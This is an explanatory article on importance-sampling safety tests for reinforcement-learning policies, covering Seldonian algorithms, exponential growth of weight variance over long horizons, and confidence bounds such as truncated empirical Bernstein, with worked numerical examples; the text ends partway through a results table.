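# Importance weights in safety tests: why long runs make high-confidence bounds hard, and what can be done

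## What a safety test on logged data has to show

A policy is a rule for making decisions in sequence. It sets the probability of each possible action in each situation, or state. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, learns policies from data. Off-policy evaluation uses records from an older policy to estimate how well a new one would do before anyone runs it. A safety test on logged data should accept the new policy only when the records support the claim that it reaches a required level of performance, with a chance of error that the user has fixed beforehand.

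The standard tool is importance sampling, which counts each recorded outcome more or less heavily depending on how likely the new policy would be to produce it. When an outcome depends on dozens of decisions in a row, these weights become very uneven, and a 95% confidence bound can be too loose to use.

Some vocabulary first. The policy that produced the records is the *behaviour policy*, π_b, and the new one is the *evaluation policy*, π_e. One recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to end is a *run* (other names are trajectory, episode and history). The number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, T. A run's *return* is the sum of its rewards, sometimes with later rewards discounted by a factor γ, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

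R = (r_1 + γ r_2 + … + γ^(T−1) r_T − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min and R_max are lower and upper limits on the sum. The rescaling makes every return non-negative, and part of the argument below depends on that. The test concerns π_e's expected return, which is the average return its runs would have.

### Why test before running the policy

One example is the bolus calculator, which sets the insulin dose that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar and too little leaves it too high, as UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page explains. The right dose differs from person to person, which is a reason to let a program adapt the calculator. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) compared two learning algorithms on this task in a detailed simulator of human metabolism. One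 adopted whichever policy its importance-sampling estimate ranked highest. Its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, but it still often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The other algorithm was similar but had to pass a safety test before changing anything. In 200 trials it never made low blood sugar more common, and it still found improvements with one to five months of data. No patients took part, so these results are evidence about the algorithms and not about any treatment.

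In marketing, a worse policy loses money. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) built a simulator from the website data of a Fortune 50 company. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times per user, and each click earned a reward of 1. When the choices were random, only about 0.38% of steps brought a click, so most runs had no clicks. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one about 0.086. Noise can easily hide a gap that small, so Thomas and colleagues argue that an estimate without a stated confidence is not enough to justify switching policies.

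### The two-part test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, set out the whole procedure. The user supplies the logged runs, each labelled with the policy that produced it, together with a required level of expected return and an error probability δ. Then:

1. Split the runs into a small training part and a larger test part. The authors put one fifth in the first and four fifths in the second.
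2. Use the training part to pick one candidate policy.
3. Use the test part to compute a lower bound on the candidate's expected return, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Accept the candidate if the bound reaches the required level. Otherwise return *No Solution Found*.

For instance, of 12,500 logged runs, 2,500 would go to the search and 10,000 to the test. Any learning method may supply the candidate, although some choices are much more likely to pass than others. The validity of step 3 depends on the bound and on keeping the test runs out of the choice of candidate.

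The required level is usually the performance of the policy already in use. *Lecture 15* of a Stanford course (Brunskill, 2019) defines a safe algorithm as one that, with probability at least 1 − δ, will not replace the current policy with a worse one. In practice, the current policy's performance is itself an estimate. If that estimate is too low, a candidate can pass the test and still be worse than the current policy, and δ does not account for this error.

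*High Confidence Policy Improvement* guarantees that the probability of returning a policy below the required level is at most δ. This probability describes the procedure before it sees the data, so an accepted policy is not necessarily good with probability 1 − δ. For example, a test that ignores the data and accepts at random 5% of the time meets the guarantee at δ = 0.05, because it cannot accept a bad policy more than 5% of the time. Yet if the user has set a level that no policy can reach, every policy it accepts is bad. A test that always returns No Solution Found also meets the guarantee, but it is useless. A useful test must therefore also accept good policies reasonably often, which the guarantee does not require.

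No Solution Found therefore does not show that the candidate is unsafe. UMass Amherst gives two reasons why an algorithm needs to be able to give this answer. The user may have asked for something impossible, or may have asked for very high confidence while supplying little data. Mountain Car, a standard simulated control task, illustrates the second reason. Thomas and colleagues used a bound that does not assume normality, and their method never changed the policy with 50 runs but did improve it with 900.

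### Why only one candidate gets tested

Suppose the search produces two candidates, and an analyst tests both on all the data and adopts whichever passes. Each test passes a bad policy with probability at most δ. If both candidates are bad, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as 2δ, or 10% at δ = 0.05. This bound holds even though two tests on the same runs are not independent. A real search compares hundreds of policies or more, so the probability of adopting a bad one can be far above the nominal 5%. Setting the test part of the data aside and using it only once avoids the problem.

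"High Confidence Policy Improvement" (2015) also describes a version of its procedure that runs in rounds, collecting new data and proposing a new policy each time. The guarantee holds for each round separately, so the risk of accepting at least one bad policy can grow as rounds are added. Over k rounds, that risk is at most min{1, kδ}, where δ is the limit for a single round. The published paper gave 2δ instead, which Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 1 after twenty rounds and no longer guarantees anything. The limit may be loose, since Thomas leaves open whether the smaller value 1 − (1 − δ)^k holds, which would be about 64% for twenty rounds.

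A less obvious form of the same mistake is to use old test runs to help choose the next candidate and then test that candidate on them again. Thomas and colleagues note that the weighted returns may then no longer be unbiased. They still recommend a variant that does this, because the pool of test data grows with every round and they expect the bias to be small compared with how conservative their guaranteed bound is. They observed error rates of zero on two tasks and below 0.6% on Mountain Car, against an allowed 5%. These results are reassuring for those three tasks, but I would not rely on them where a false acceptance could injure someone. Revising a rejected candidate and testing it again on the same data can introduce the same bias.

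### What "Seldonian" means

The 2019 paper generalises the test beyond a floor on return. Let D be the data, a(D) the solution that an algorithm a returns, and g a measure of undesirable behaviour, positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. An algorithm is *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, if it satisfies

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

for the g and δ that the user chooses, with No Solution Found counted as acceptable. A floor on return is the special case in which g is the required level minus the policy's expected return. The user can impose several constraints at once, each with its own δ. Thomas and colleagues use the term *quasi-Seldonian* for algorithms that rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as treating an average as normally distributed when the sample is finite.

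The framework is meant to move the burden of ensuring good behaviour from the person who applies an algorithm to the person who designs it. A doctor using a bolus calculator has to be able to recognise low blood sugar in a record, but doesn't need to know which settings cause it. Its authors state that the framework does nothing about undesirable behaviour that the user never thought of.

### Where the importance weight comes from

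Step 3 asks for a bound on π_e's expected return, and the test part holds only runs of π_b. The way across starts from the probability of a whole run h under a policy π. The environment draws a first state, the policy picks an action, the environment answers with a reward and a new state, and so on:

P(h | π) = p(s_1) × π(a_1 | s_1) × p(r_1, s_2 | s_1, a_1) × π(a_2 | s_2) × …

The factors marked p belong to the environment, and nobody knows them. But they are the same whichever policy is acting. Divide the run's probability under π_e by its probability under π_b and they all cancel. What remains is the *importance weight*:

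w(h) = P(h | π_e) / P(h | π_b) = product over t = 1, …, T of π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

Each factor is a *step ratio*. An analyst can compute the weight from the two policies' probabilities for the logged actions, without a model of patients or shoppers. The derivation also works when the log holds only partial observations of the state, provided both policies choose actions based on those observations.

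Multiply each run's return by its weight, and the average over π_b's runs comes out right:

mean of w·R under π_b = Σ P(h | π_b) × [P(h | π_e) / P(h | π_b)] × R(h) = Σ P(h | π_e) × R(h)

The last sum is π_e's expected return, so the *importance-weighted return* w·R is an unbiased estimate of it, even from a single run. Setting R = 1 everywhere shows that the weights have mean 1. An unbiased estimate is correct on average over all possible logs, but the estimate from any one log may not be close.

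### The running example

The numerical examples from here on use a simple case with one state and two actions, A and B. The behaviour policy picks A with probability 0.5, and the evaluation policy picks A with probability 0.8. The horizon is 20 or 50 steps. The test part of the data contains 10,000 logged runs, and δ is 0.05. The example leaves rewards unspecified because the importance weights do not depend on them.

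Only two step ratios can occur: 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A, and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. Take a run of just five steps, A, A, B, A, B. Its weight is

1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.655

Dividing the probabilities of the whole sequence under the two policies gives the same weight. The sequence has probability 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.02048 under π_e and 0.5⁵ = 0.03125 under π_b, so the weight is 0.02048 / 0.03125 ≈ 0.655. If the run's return were 0.6, its importance-weighted return would be about 0.39.

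With two steps, we can check unbiasedness by listing every possible run. The runs AA, AB, BA and BB each have probability 0.25 under π_b, and their weights are 2.56, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.16, which average to 1. For this check only, the return is the share of steps on which the policy picked A, so the four returns are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The weighted returns are then 2.56, 0.32, 0.32 and 0, and their mean is 0.8, which is the expected return of π_e. A quarter of the runs supply four fifths of the total after only two steps, and the imbalance is far worse at T = 20.

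### The support condition

The cancellation argument sums only over runs that π_b can produce, so the sum equals π_e's expected return only if π_b can produce every run that π_e can. The *support condition* is therefore that π_b must give a positive probability to every action that π_e might take, in every state where π_e might take it. The log doesn't reveal a violation through a division by zero, because an action with probability zero under π_b never appears in the data.

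When the condition fails, the runs that π_b cannot produce drop out of the sum. Since returns are non-negative, dropping terms cannot raise the sum, so the expected estimate is at most the true value. Thomas and colleagues prove this in an appendix to the evaluation paper and conclude that their lower bound remains valid.

A one-step case shows why the scaling matters. Let π_b always pick A, which returns 0.5, and let π_e pick A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. If B returns 1, π_e's true expected return is 0.6, but the estimate averages 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which errs on the safe side. If B instead returns −1 and the analyst skips the rescaling, the true value is 0.2 but the estimate still averages 0.4, because π_b never picks B and the logged data therefore omit its harm. Rescaling returns from the range −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1 changes A's return to 0.75 and B's to 0, and the true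 value and the average estimate are then both 0.6. In effect, the rescaled estimate gives every run that π_b never produces the worst possible return, which is a sensible default for a safety test.

### What else has to hold

The runs must be independent of one another. In the insulin study each run was one day, so with a real patient one would have to check whether one day's doses still affect the next day's readings.

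The environment must also stay the same between logging and deployment. Thomas and colleagues warn that otherwise the guarantee is only approximate, and mention that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day because users' behaviour drifts. Collecting more logged data doesn't fix this, because it only tightens the bound on how the policy would have performed in the past.

Finally, the action probabilities in the log must be correct, because small errors compound over the steps of a run. Suppose the log in the running example records a probability of 0.5 for A, but π_b picked A with probability 0.51. The average step ratio is then 0.51 × 1.6 + 0.49 × 0.4 = 1.012 instead of 1. The mean weight becomes 1.012²⁰, or about 1.27, over 20 steps and about 1.82 over 50 steps. If every run had the same return, the estimate of π_e's performance would be too high by an average of 27% for 20-step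 runs and 82% for 50-step runs.

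## Why the weights spread out as runs get longer

An error of 0.01 in one action probability grew to an 82% error over 50 steps because a run's weight is the product of its step ratios. Correct ratios compound in the same way, so even with a perfect log, the weights spread further apart with each extra step, until almost all of them are close to zero and a very few are enormous.

### Each step multiplies the second moment

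The *second moment* of the weight is the mean of w². Since the mean weight is 1, the variance is the second moment minus 1.

In the running example, π_b picks each action without regard to the earlier ones, so the step ratios in a run are independent. The mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. Writing ρ for the ratio at a single step, this gives

mean of w² = (mean of ρ²)^T

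Under π_b, ρ is 1.6 half the time and 0.4 half the time, so the mean of ρ² is

0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36

The second moment is therefore 1.36²⁰ ≈ 469 at T = 20 and 1.36⁵⁰ ≈ 4.75 million at T = 50. The mean weight follows the same rule, but it stays at 1 for every T because the mean of ρ is 1.

The mean of ρ² equals 1 plus the variance of ρ, so it exceeds 1 whenever the two policies differ. Any fixed difference between them produces exponential growth, and the size of the difference only sets the rate.

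With 10,000 runs, the average weight has a standard deviation of √(468 / 10,000) ≈ 0.22 at T = 20 and about 21.8 at T = 50. If every run returned 0.5, the estimate of π_e's performance at T = 50 would have a standard deviation of 10.9, although the true value must lie between 0 and 1.

With more than one state, the step ratios are no longer independent, because an action changes which state comes next. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, handle this by working backwards from the last step. If the mean of ρ² is at most M² in every state, the last step multiplies the second moment by at most M², whatever happened earlier in the run. Removing that step and repeating the argument gives an upper bound of M^(2T) for a run of T steps. Steps at which the two policies agree have a ratio of 1 and leave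 the second moment unchanged. If the policies in a 50-step problem differed at only 20 steps, with the running example's probabilities at those steps, the second moment would be 469 instead of 4.75 million.

*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) gives a cruder limit that uses only the largest possible step ratio. It follows from a general inequality that the variance of any quantity is at most a quarter of its squared range. In the running example at T = 20, with returns between 0 and 1, the weighted return is at most 1.6²⁰ ≈ 12,089, so the limit on its variance is about 36.5 million. The exact variance is 468 when every return equals 1. The inequality holds for any problem with bounded ratios and rewards, but here it overstates the variance's growth per step, giving a factor of 2.56 instead of 1.36.

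*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) gives the simplest extreme case. At each of T steps, π_b picks between two actions with equal probability, while π_e always picks the first. A run earns a reward of 1 at the end if it took the first action at every step, and 0 otherwise. A run that earns the reward has probability 2^(−T) under π_b and weight 2^T, and every other run has weight 0. With n runs, the variance of the estimate is (2^T − 1)/n. At T = 20, about 99% of logs with 10,000 runs would contain no run with non-zero weight, so they would give an estimate of 0 when the true value is 1.

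### Why the typical weight shrinks while the mean stays at 1

In the running example, each A raises the weight by 60% and each B lowers it by 60%, so one of each multiplies it by 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. A typical run of 20 steps under π_b has about ten of each, so its weight is about 0.64¹⁰ ≈ 0.012.

The general rule uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

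KL(p, q) = sum over actions a of p(a) × ln[ p(a) / q(a) ]

It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. The order matters, since KL(p, q) and KL(q, p) usually differ.

The logarithm of the weight is the sum of the logarithms of its step ratios. In the running example each A adds ln 1.6 = 0.470 and each B adds ln 0.4 = −0.916. Under π_b the average change per step is −0.223, which is exactly −KL(π_b, π_e). Over a long run the sum settles near T times this average, so the typical weight is about

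exp(−T × KL(π_b, π_e))

In the running example this equals 0.8^T, or about 0.012 at T = 20 and 0.000014 at T = 50.

| T | Typical weight | Mean weight | Second moment | Largest weight | Standard deviation of the average weight over 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.85 | 2.56 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1 | 21.6 | 110 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 1 | 469 | 12,089 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.000014 | 1 | 4.75 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 21.8 |

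### Which runs carry the mean

A run's weight times its probability under π_b equals its probability under π_e. Each group of runs therefore contributes a share of the expected weight equal to the probability that π_e produces a run in that group.

In the running example, π_e picks A on 80% of steps, or about 16 times in a 20-step run. Only 0.6% of 20-step runs under π_b have 16 or more A's, but these runs account for 63% of the expected weight. A log of 10,000 runs would contain about 59 of them. About 94% of runs under π_b have a weight below 1.

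At T = 50 the corresponding runs are those with 40 or more A's. They account for 58% of the expected weight but only 0.0012% of the runs that π_b produces, or about one in 84,000. A log of 10,000 runs has an 89% chance of containing none. The average weight in a log has a mean of 0.42 if the log contains no such run and 5.6 if it contains at least one. The difference is large because a single run with 40 A's has a weight of about 15,300, which alone adds 1.5 to the log's average. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is usually far too low and occasionally far too high. Low estimates lead a test to refuse good policies, and a high one could lead it to accept a bad policy unless the bound allows for rare large weights.

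The second moment depends on even rarer runs, because squaring increases the relative influence of the largest weights. At T = 50, runs with 45 or more A's account for 93% of it, but only about two in a billion runs under π_b have that many. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about the true variance from the log. In a typical log of 10,000 runs, the run with the most A's has 38. The average weight in such a log would be roughly 0.28, with an estimated standard error of about 0.11, whereas the true mean is 1 and the true standard error is 21.8.

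Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, demonstrate the same failure in a case that corresponds to 100 steps, where π_b picks A with probability 0.5 and π_e picks it with probability 0.7. They simulated up to a million runs and plotted the estimated standard deviation of the average weight beside its actual error. The estimate stayed fairly small throughout because almost all the sampled weights were close to zero and so varied little. This made the average look settled when it was not.

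### How many runs it takes for the average to settle

Physicists see the same pattern in other products of random factors. *Random multiplicative processes*, a Clark University teaching page based on a tutorial by Redner (1990), describes how a simulated average changes as the number of trials grows. At first, the most probable outcomes dominate the average. It then fluctuates widely as rare outcomes begin to appear, and approaches the true value only once the sample contains enough of them.

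Chatterjee and Diaconis work out where that last stage begins for importance sampling. The number of runs needed is roughly

n ≈ exp(L), where L = T × KL(π_e, π_b) in the running example

The arguments of KL are now in the opposite order from the formula for the typical weight. L is the average log weight of runs that π_e would produce, so exp(L) is the weight of a run that is ordinary for π_e. Such runs are about exp(L) times rarer under π_b, and the log has to be long enough to include some. If the log weights of π_e's runs usually vary by an amount s around L, a sample of somewhat more than exp(L + s) runs is enough and one of somewhat fewer than exp(L − s) is not. The smaller sample is too small even when the rewards are not unusual. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove this for a return of 1 in every run, where the sample's average weight is probably below 1.

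In the running example, KL(π_e, π_b) is 0.193 per step, so exp(L) is about 47 at T = 20 and about 15,300 at T = 50. The variation s corresponds to a factor of about 12 at T = 20 and about 50 at T = 50. A log of 10,000 runs is therefore well above the critical range at 20 steps, but at 50 steps it is in the lower part of that range.

Both numbers are much smaller than the second moments of 469 and 4.75 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this two-action case to show that a sample size based on the variance can be far larger than an accurate estimate needs. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on simulating rare events, notes that exp(L) never exceeds the second moment and can be arbitrarily far below it.

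These results show roughly how much data is needed, but their error bounds are too loose to use in a test. At T = 20 with 10,000 runs, Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives an upper bound of 1.17 on the average absolute error of the mean weight, while the actual standard deviation is 0.22. They say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

### Exponential growth with many states

The running example has a single state and independent steps. Liu and colleagues prove that also in a much wider class of problems, the typical weight goes to zero and the variance of the plain importance-sampling estimator grows exponentially with T.

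Their first condition is that the sequence of states and actions under π_b settles into the same long-run distribution from any starting point and does not cycle. The second concerns how quickly it settles. Some function B of the state and action, never below 1, must shrink in expectation by a fixed proportion at each step except inside a central region, so that the process keeps returning to that region at a fast, regular rate. For the lower bound on the variance, the step ratios must also stay between two fixed positive limits, which rules out a π_e that never takes some action that π_b takes. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

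Let c be KL(π_b, π_e), averaged over the states that π_b visits in the long run. By Theorem 3 of the paper, if the log ratio is also a continuous function of state and action, then as T grows

w^(1/T) → exp(−c) with probability 1

In the running example, exp(−c) is 0.8. The proof is the same as for the typical weight, except that it uses a law of large numbers for dependent sequences instead of the one for independent steps. The weight therefore converges to zero *almost surely* (with probability 1). The weighted return does too, because the return grows at most linearly in T while the weight shrinks exponentially.

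The estimate is still unbiased. Theorem 3 describes a single run that keeps getting longer. If T stays fixed and the number of runs grows instead, the average weight still converges to 1. A log with a fixed number of very long runs is closer to the first case, so its estimate will almost certainly be close to zero, whatever the true value of π_e.

Theorem 4 covers the variance. Let v be π_e's expected total reward. For all T above some threshold, the variance of a single weighted return is at least

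(v²/4) × exp( T c² / (8 c_1² B_max) ) − v²

Here B_max is the largest value of B, and c_1 is a constant that tends to be larger when early actions affect later ratios for a long time. The variance is also at most T² M^(2T) − v², where M² is the upper bound on the one-step second moment. The factor T² appears because the total reward can be as large as T, and it disappears if returns are rescaled to between 0 and 1.

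The upper bound comes from working backwards through the steps. The argument for the lower bound is short enough to give in full:

1. The weighted return has mean v. Its values up to v/2 can supply at most v/2 of that mean, so the values above v/2 must supply at least the other half.
2. Let p be the probability of a value above v/2. Those values must then average at least v/(2p).
3. The second moment is therefore at least p × (v/(2p))² = v²/(4p).
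4. A value above v/2 requires a weight that is not too small. The log weight drifts down by about c per step, so it would have to finish roughly cT/2 or more above its expected level. A standard inequality for sums with bounded steps, Azuma's, makes the probability of this exponentially small in T.
5. Since p is exponentially small, v²/(4p) is exponentially large.

Liu and colleagues treat log v as a constant in step 4. The argument also works if v changes slowly with T, but not if π_e's expected reward shrinks exponentially as runs get longer. The bound needs B_max to be finite, since otherwise the exponent is zero.

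The theorem establishes the form of the growth, but its lower bound is far below the true second moment. In the running example, the exponent in the bound is at most 0.013 per step, while the true exponent is 0.307 per step. The bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, until T passes about 107. Most of the loss comes from step 3. With every return equal to 1 and T = 50, the exact value of p is 1.6%, so step 3 guarantees a second moment of only about 15, compared with the true 4.75 million. Step 4 replaces the exact p with the limit from Azuma's inequality, which lowers the guarantee to at most about 0.5.

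The result applies to the plain estimator, which multiplies the total return by the weight for the whole run. Under further conditions, variance can grow more slowly as runs get longer for estimators that weight each reward separately or use ratios of state frequencies.

### What "heavy-tailed" means here

Writers on off-policy evaluation often call importance weights heavy-tailed. Strictly, a quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. A heavy-tailed distribution can have finite or infinite variance.

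The weight in the running example is not heavy-tailed in this sense, because it cannot exceed 1.6^T. The weight is also bounded whenever there are finitely many states and actions and the support condition holds, because the largest step ratio is then finite and the weight cannot exceed that ratio to the power T. All moments of a bounded weight are finite, including the variance, so the average over n runs approaches a normal distribution as n grows. With infinitely many states, the ratios may have no upper limit unless π_b's probabilities also stay above some fixed positive number.

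The weights approximately follow a *log-normal* distribution, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal. This follows from the central limit theorem, because the log weight is a sum of many similar terms. *Lognormals and friends* (2020), a handout for a University of Vermont course on complex systems, lists the log-normal among the heavy-tailed distributions, although all its moments are finite. At T = 50 in the running example, the log weight has mean −11.2 and standard deviation 4.9. A run whose log weight is one standard deviation above the mean therefore has about 135 times the typical weight, and a run two standard deviations above has about 18,000 times.

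*Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) uses the log-normal shape to explain why the variance grows exponentially. Its formula for the variance is exp(T × V) − 1, where V is the variance of the log ratio at one step. The variance does grow exponentially, but the formula estimates its size poorly. In the running example, where V is 0.48, the formula gives about 14,900 at T = 20 instead of the exact 468, and 27 billion at T = 50 instead of 4.75 million.

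The central limit theorem describes the middle of a distribution, but the second moment depends on the far tail. A log-normal with the mean and spread found at T = 50 would get most of its second moment from weights near e^37, even though the largest possible weight is e^23.5. An analyst should therefore not calculate the variance from a normal curve fitted to the log weights, however close the fit looks.

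The variance of the weights is finite, but the normal approximation for the average is safe only when the sample includes the runs that determine that variance. At T = 50 that would take billions of runs, so in an ordinary log of 10,000 runs the weights behave much as they would if the variance were infinite.

### Continuous actions can make the variance infinite

Many decisions are amounts, such as the size of an insulin dose, rather than choices from a list. The step ratio is then a ratio of two probability densities, and it may have no largest value even when π_b can produce every dose that π_e can.

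Suppose both policies draw the dose from a normal distribution with the same mean m, π_b with variance s_b² and π_e with variance s_e². The one-step second moment is the integral of π_e(a)²/π_b(a) over all doses a. Apart from a constant, the function inside the integral is

exp( −(a − m)² × [ 1/s_e² − 1/(2 s_b²) ] )

The integral is finite if the bracket is positive, because the function then falls toward zero as a moves away from m. Otherwise the function stays level or rises, and the integral is infinite. The second moment is therefore infinite exactly when s_e² is at least twice s_b². One such step in a run makes the variance of the whole weight infinite.

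Below that point, with k = s_e²/s_b², the one-step second moment is 1/√(k(2 − k)). If π_e's variance is 1.5 times π_b's, this is about 1.15, which compounds to about 18 over 20 steps and 1,300 over 50. These figures are smaller than those for the running example, but the ratio has no upper limit for any k above 1. At k = 1.5, the variance is finite but the third moment is infinite. If π_e's doses vary less than π_b's, the ratio does have an upper limit, s_b/s_e, which it reaches at m.

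An analyst cannot observe an infinite variance directly, because any finite set of weights has a finite sample variance. In simulations where the true variance is infinite, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) finds a much larger sample variance with 10,000 draws than with 100. The paper concludes that the plain estimate is still consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as the number of draws grows without limit, but that an analyst cannot in general trust it at any finite sample size.

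An estimate can be accurate even when the variance is infinite. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that if the second moment is infinite but the KL divergence is finite, the number of runs required is again about exp(L). For two normal policies with k = 2, KL(π_e, π_b) is 0.153 per step, so exp(L) is about 2,100 at T = 50. This is lower than the 15,300 in the running example, where the variance is finite.

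## Choosing a bound that holds whatever the distribution

An importance-sampling estimate can be close to the true value even when we can't tell that from the log. A safety test therefore needs a *guaranteed bound*, a lower limit on π_e's expected return that is wrong with probability at most δ. This guarantee must hold at any sample size, without assuming a normal distribution. Several inequalities give such a bound, but their results can differ by millions on the same log of long runs.

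In the formulas below, X is a run's importance-weighted return, X̄ is its average over n runs, and μ is π_e's expected return. The *range* b is the largest value X could take, even if no run in the log reached it. In the running example, every run returns 1, so μ = 1 and X is the weight. The figures use exact means, variances and probabilities under π_b, so figures estimated from a real log would differ somewhat.

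### Two bounds that depend on the range

The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality needs only independent values between 0 and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ X̄ − b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

At T = 20 the range is 12,089 and the square root is 0.0122, so the margin is about 148 and the bound is about −147. Returns are never negative, so this bound provides no new information. Reducing the margin to 0.5 would take about 876 million runs.

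The margin is so wide because the formula uses only b to describe how X varies. It therefore has to cover the worst distribution with that range, in which X often equals b. In the running example, only about one run in a million has a weight of 12,089.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, use the sample variance V as well:

μ ≥ X̄ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

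The proof starts from Bennett's inequality, which gives a similar bound when the true variance is known. Maurer and Pontil add a confidence limit on the standard deviation. Each of these two bounds may fail with probability δ/2, so the formula contains ln(2/δ). The values must be independent, but they need not have the same distribution, so the log may combine runs from several behaviour policies.

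This bound divides the range by n instead of √n. At T = 20 the variance term is 0.59 and the range term is 10.4, so the bound is about −10, which is much better than −147 but still useless. Nearly all of the margin comes from a value that has about a 1% chance of appearing in a log of 10,000 runs.

### Anderson's bound

Anderson's inequality (1969) does not use b. It first puts a limit on the whole distribution of X. With ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), the probability that X exceeds x is at least the share of the log above x, minus ε, for every x at once. The mean of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve of these probabilities, so adding up their lower limits gives a lower limit on the mean. If z_1 ≤ … ≤ z_n are the sorted values and z_0 = 0, then

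μ ≥ sum over i = 0, …, n − 1 of (z_(i+1) − z_i) × max{0, 1 − i/n − ε}

In their 2015 evaluation paper, Thomas and colleagues write that this bound depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one. In a log of any size, it is even less sensitive to large values, because the largest ones cancel and the bound equals the average of the log with the top share ε of the values replaced by zero. With 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.0136, so the largest 136 values count as zero.

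That is a heavy loss for importance weights, because those runs contribute most of the mean. The bound is about 0.28 at T = 20. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) gives a one-sided version, valid for δ up to 0.5, that replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ) and raises the bound to about 0.30.

Anderson's bound also requires *identically distributed* values, so all the runs must come from a single behaviour policy. This rules out a log that a company collected from several versions of its system.

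### Cutting off the upper tail

Thomas and colleagues wanted a bound that ignores b, like Anderson's, but accepts runs from several policies, like Maurer and Pontil's. Their solution is *truncation*. Choose a threshold c, replace every value above c by c, and apply the empirical Bernstein bound to the result. Writing Y = min(X, c), with average Ȳ and sample variance V_c,

μ ≥ Ȳ − √( 2V_c ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

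The proof is short:

1. Y is never larger than X, so the mean of Y is at most the mean of X, which is at most μ. (It is below μ if the support condition fails.)
2. Y/c lies between 0 and 1 whatever the range of X, so Maurer and Pontil's theorem applies to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the right-hand side above is at most the mean of Y.
3. Whenever that happens, the right-hand side is also at most μ.

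The bias from truncation can only make a lower bound on μ more cautious. The analyst does not need to know b, which may even be infinite. The argument relies on X having a lower limit of zero, and truncating the upper tail does not give a valid upper bound on μ.

The published theorem is slightly more general. It allows a separate threshold c_i for each run and weights the runs by 1/c_i, which can help when some behaviour policies are much closer to π_e than others.

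### How to choose c

A low threshold discards part of the mean. A high threshold brings back the large range and variance. In the running example at T = 20:

| c | Mean after truncation | Variance term | Range term | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.86 | −0.27 |
| 12,089 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 10.4 | −10.0 |

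The best threshold is close to 50, which gives a bound of about 0.50. Truncation removes about a third of the true value, and the statistical margin accounts for the rest of the gap between the bound and the true value.

At T = 50 the best threshold falls to about 15, although the largest possible weight has risen to 16 billion. Most of the mean now comes from runs that the log is unlikely to contain, so a higher threshold would add more to the margin than to the mean. The bound is about 0.04, so a policy that always earns the maximum return would fail a test that required only 0.1.

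The theorem requires the analyst to fix c before looking at the values that go into the bound. Trying a hundred thresholds on one log and reporting the best bound can push the error probability above δ, just as testing many candidates can. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside a random twentieth of the data. They use its mean and variance to predict the bound each c would give on the rest, and choose the c with the best predicted bound. They also require c to be at least 1, since μ is at most 1.

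Of 10,000 test runs, 500 are used to choose c and 9,500 to compute the bound. Setting aside the 500 lowers the bound at T = 20 by only about 0.005. A sample of 500 is small for choosing c, since on average just three of its runs have a weight of 47 or more. But the bound stays valid even when c is chosen poorly. It is only looser, and in the table a threshold four times too high lowers the bound by only about 0.05. Thomas and colleagues call their method of choosing c ad hoc.

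An analyst can also choose the threshold c without test data, by using the runs from the search for the candidate policy. These are separate from the test runs, so the threshold doesn't depend on the test data, as the bound requires. The weighted returns from the search runs will tend to be too high, because the search picked the candidate that did well on them, but this affects only how well c is chosen.

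### What the bounds gave in the 2015 experiments

Thomas and colleagues compared the four bounds on a simplified Mountain Car task with T = 20 and 100,000 runs. The old policy performed poorly, and the new policy was a version of it modified in a direction expected to improve it. The average weighted return was 0.191, and the largest weighted return in the log was about 316.

| Bound (95% confidence) | Result |
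|---|---|
| Truncated | 0.154 |
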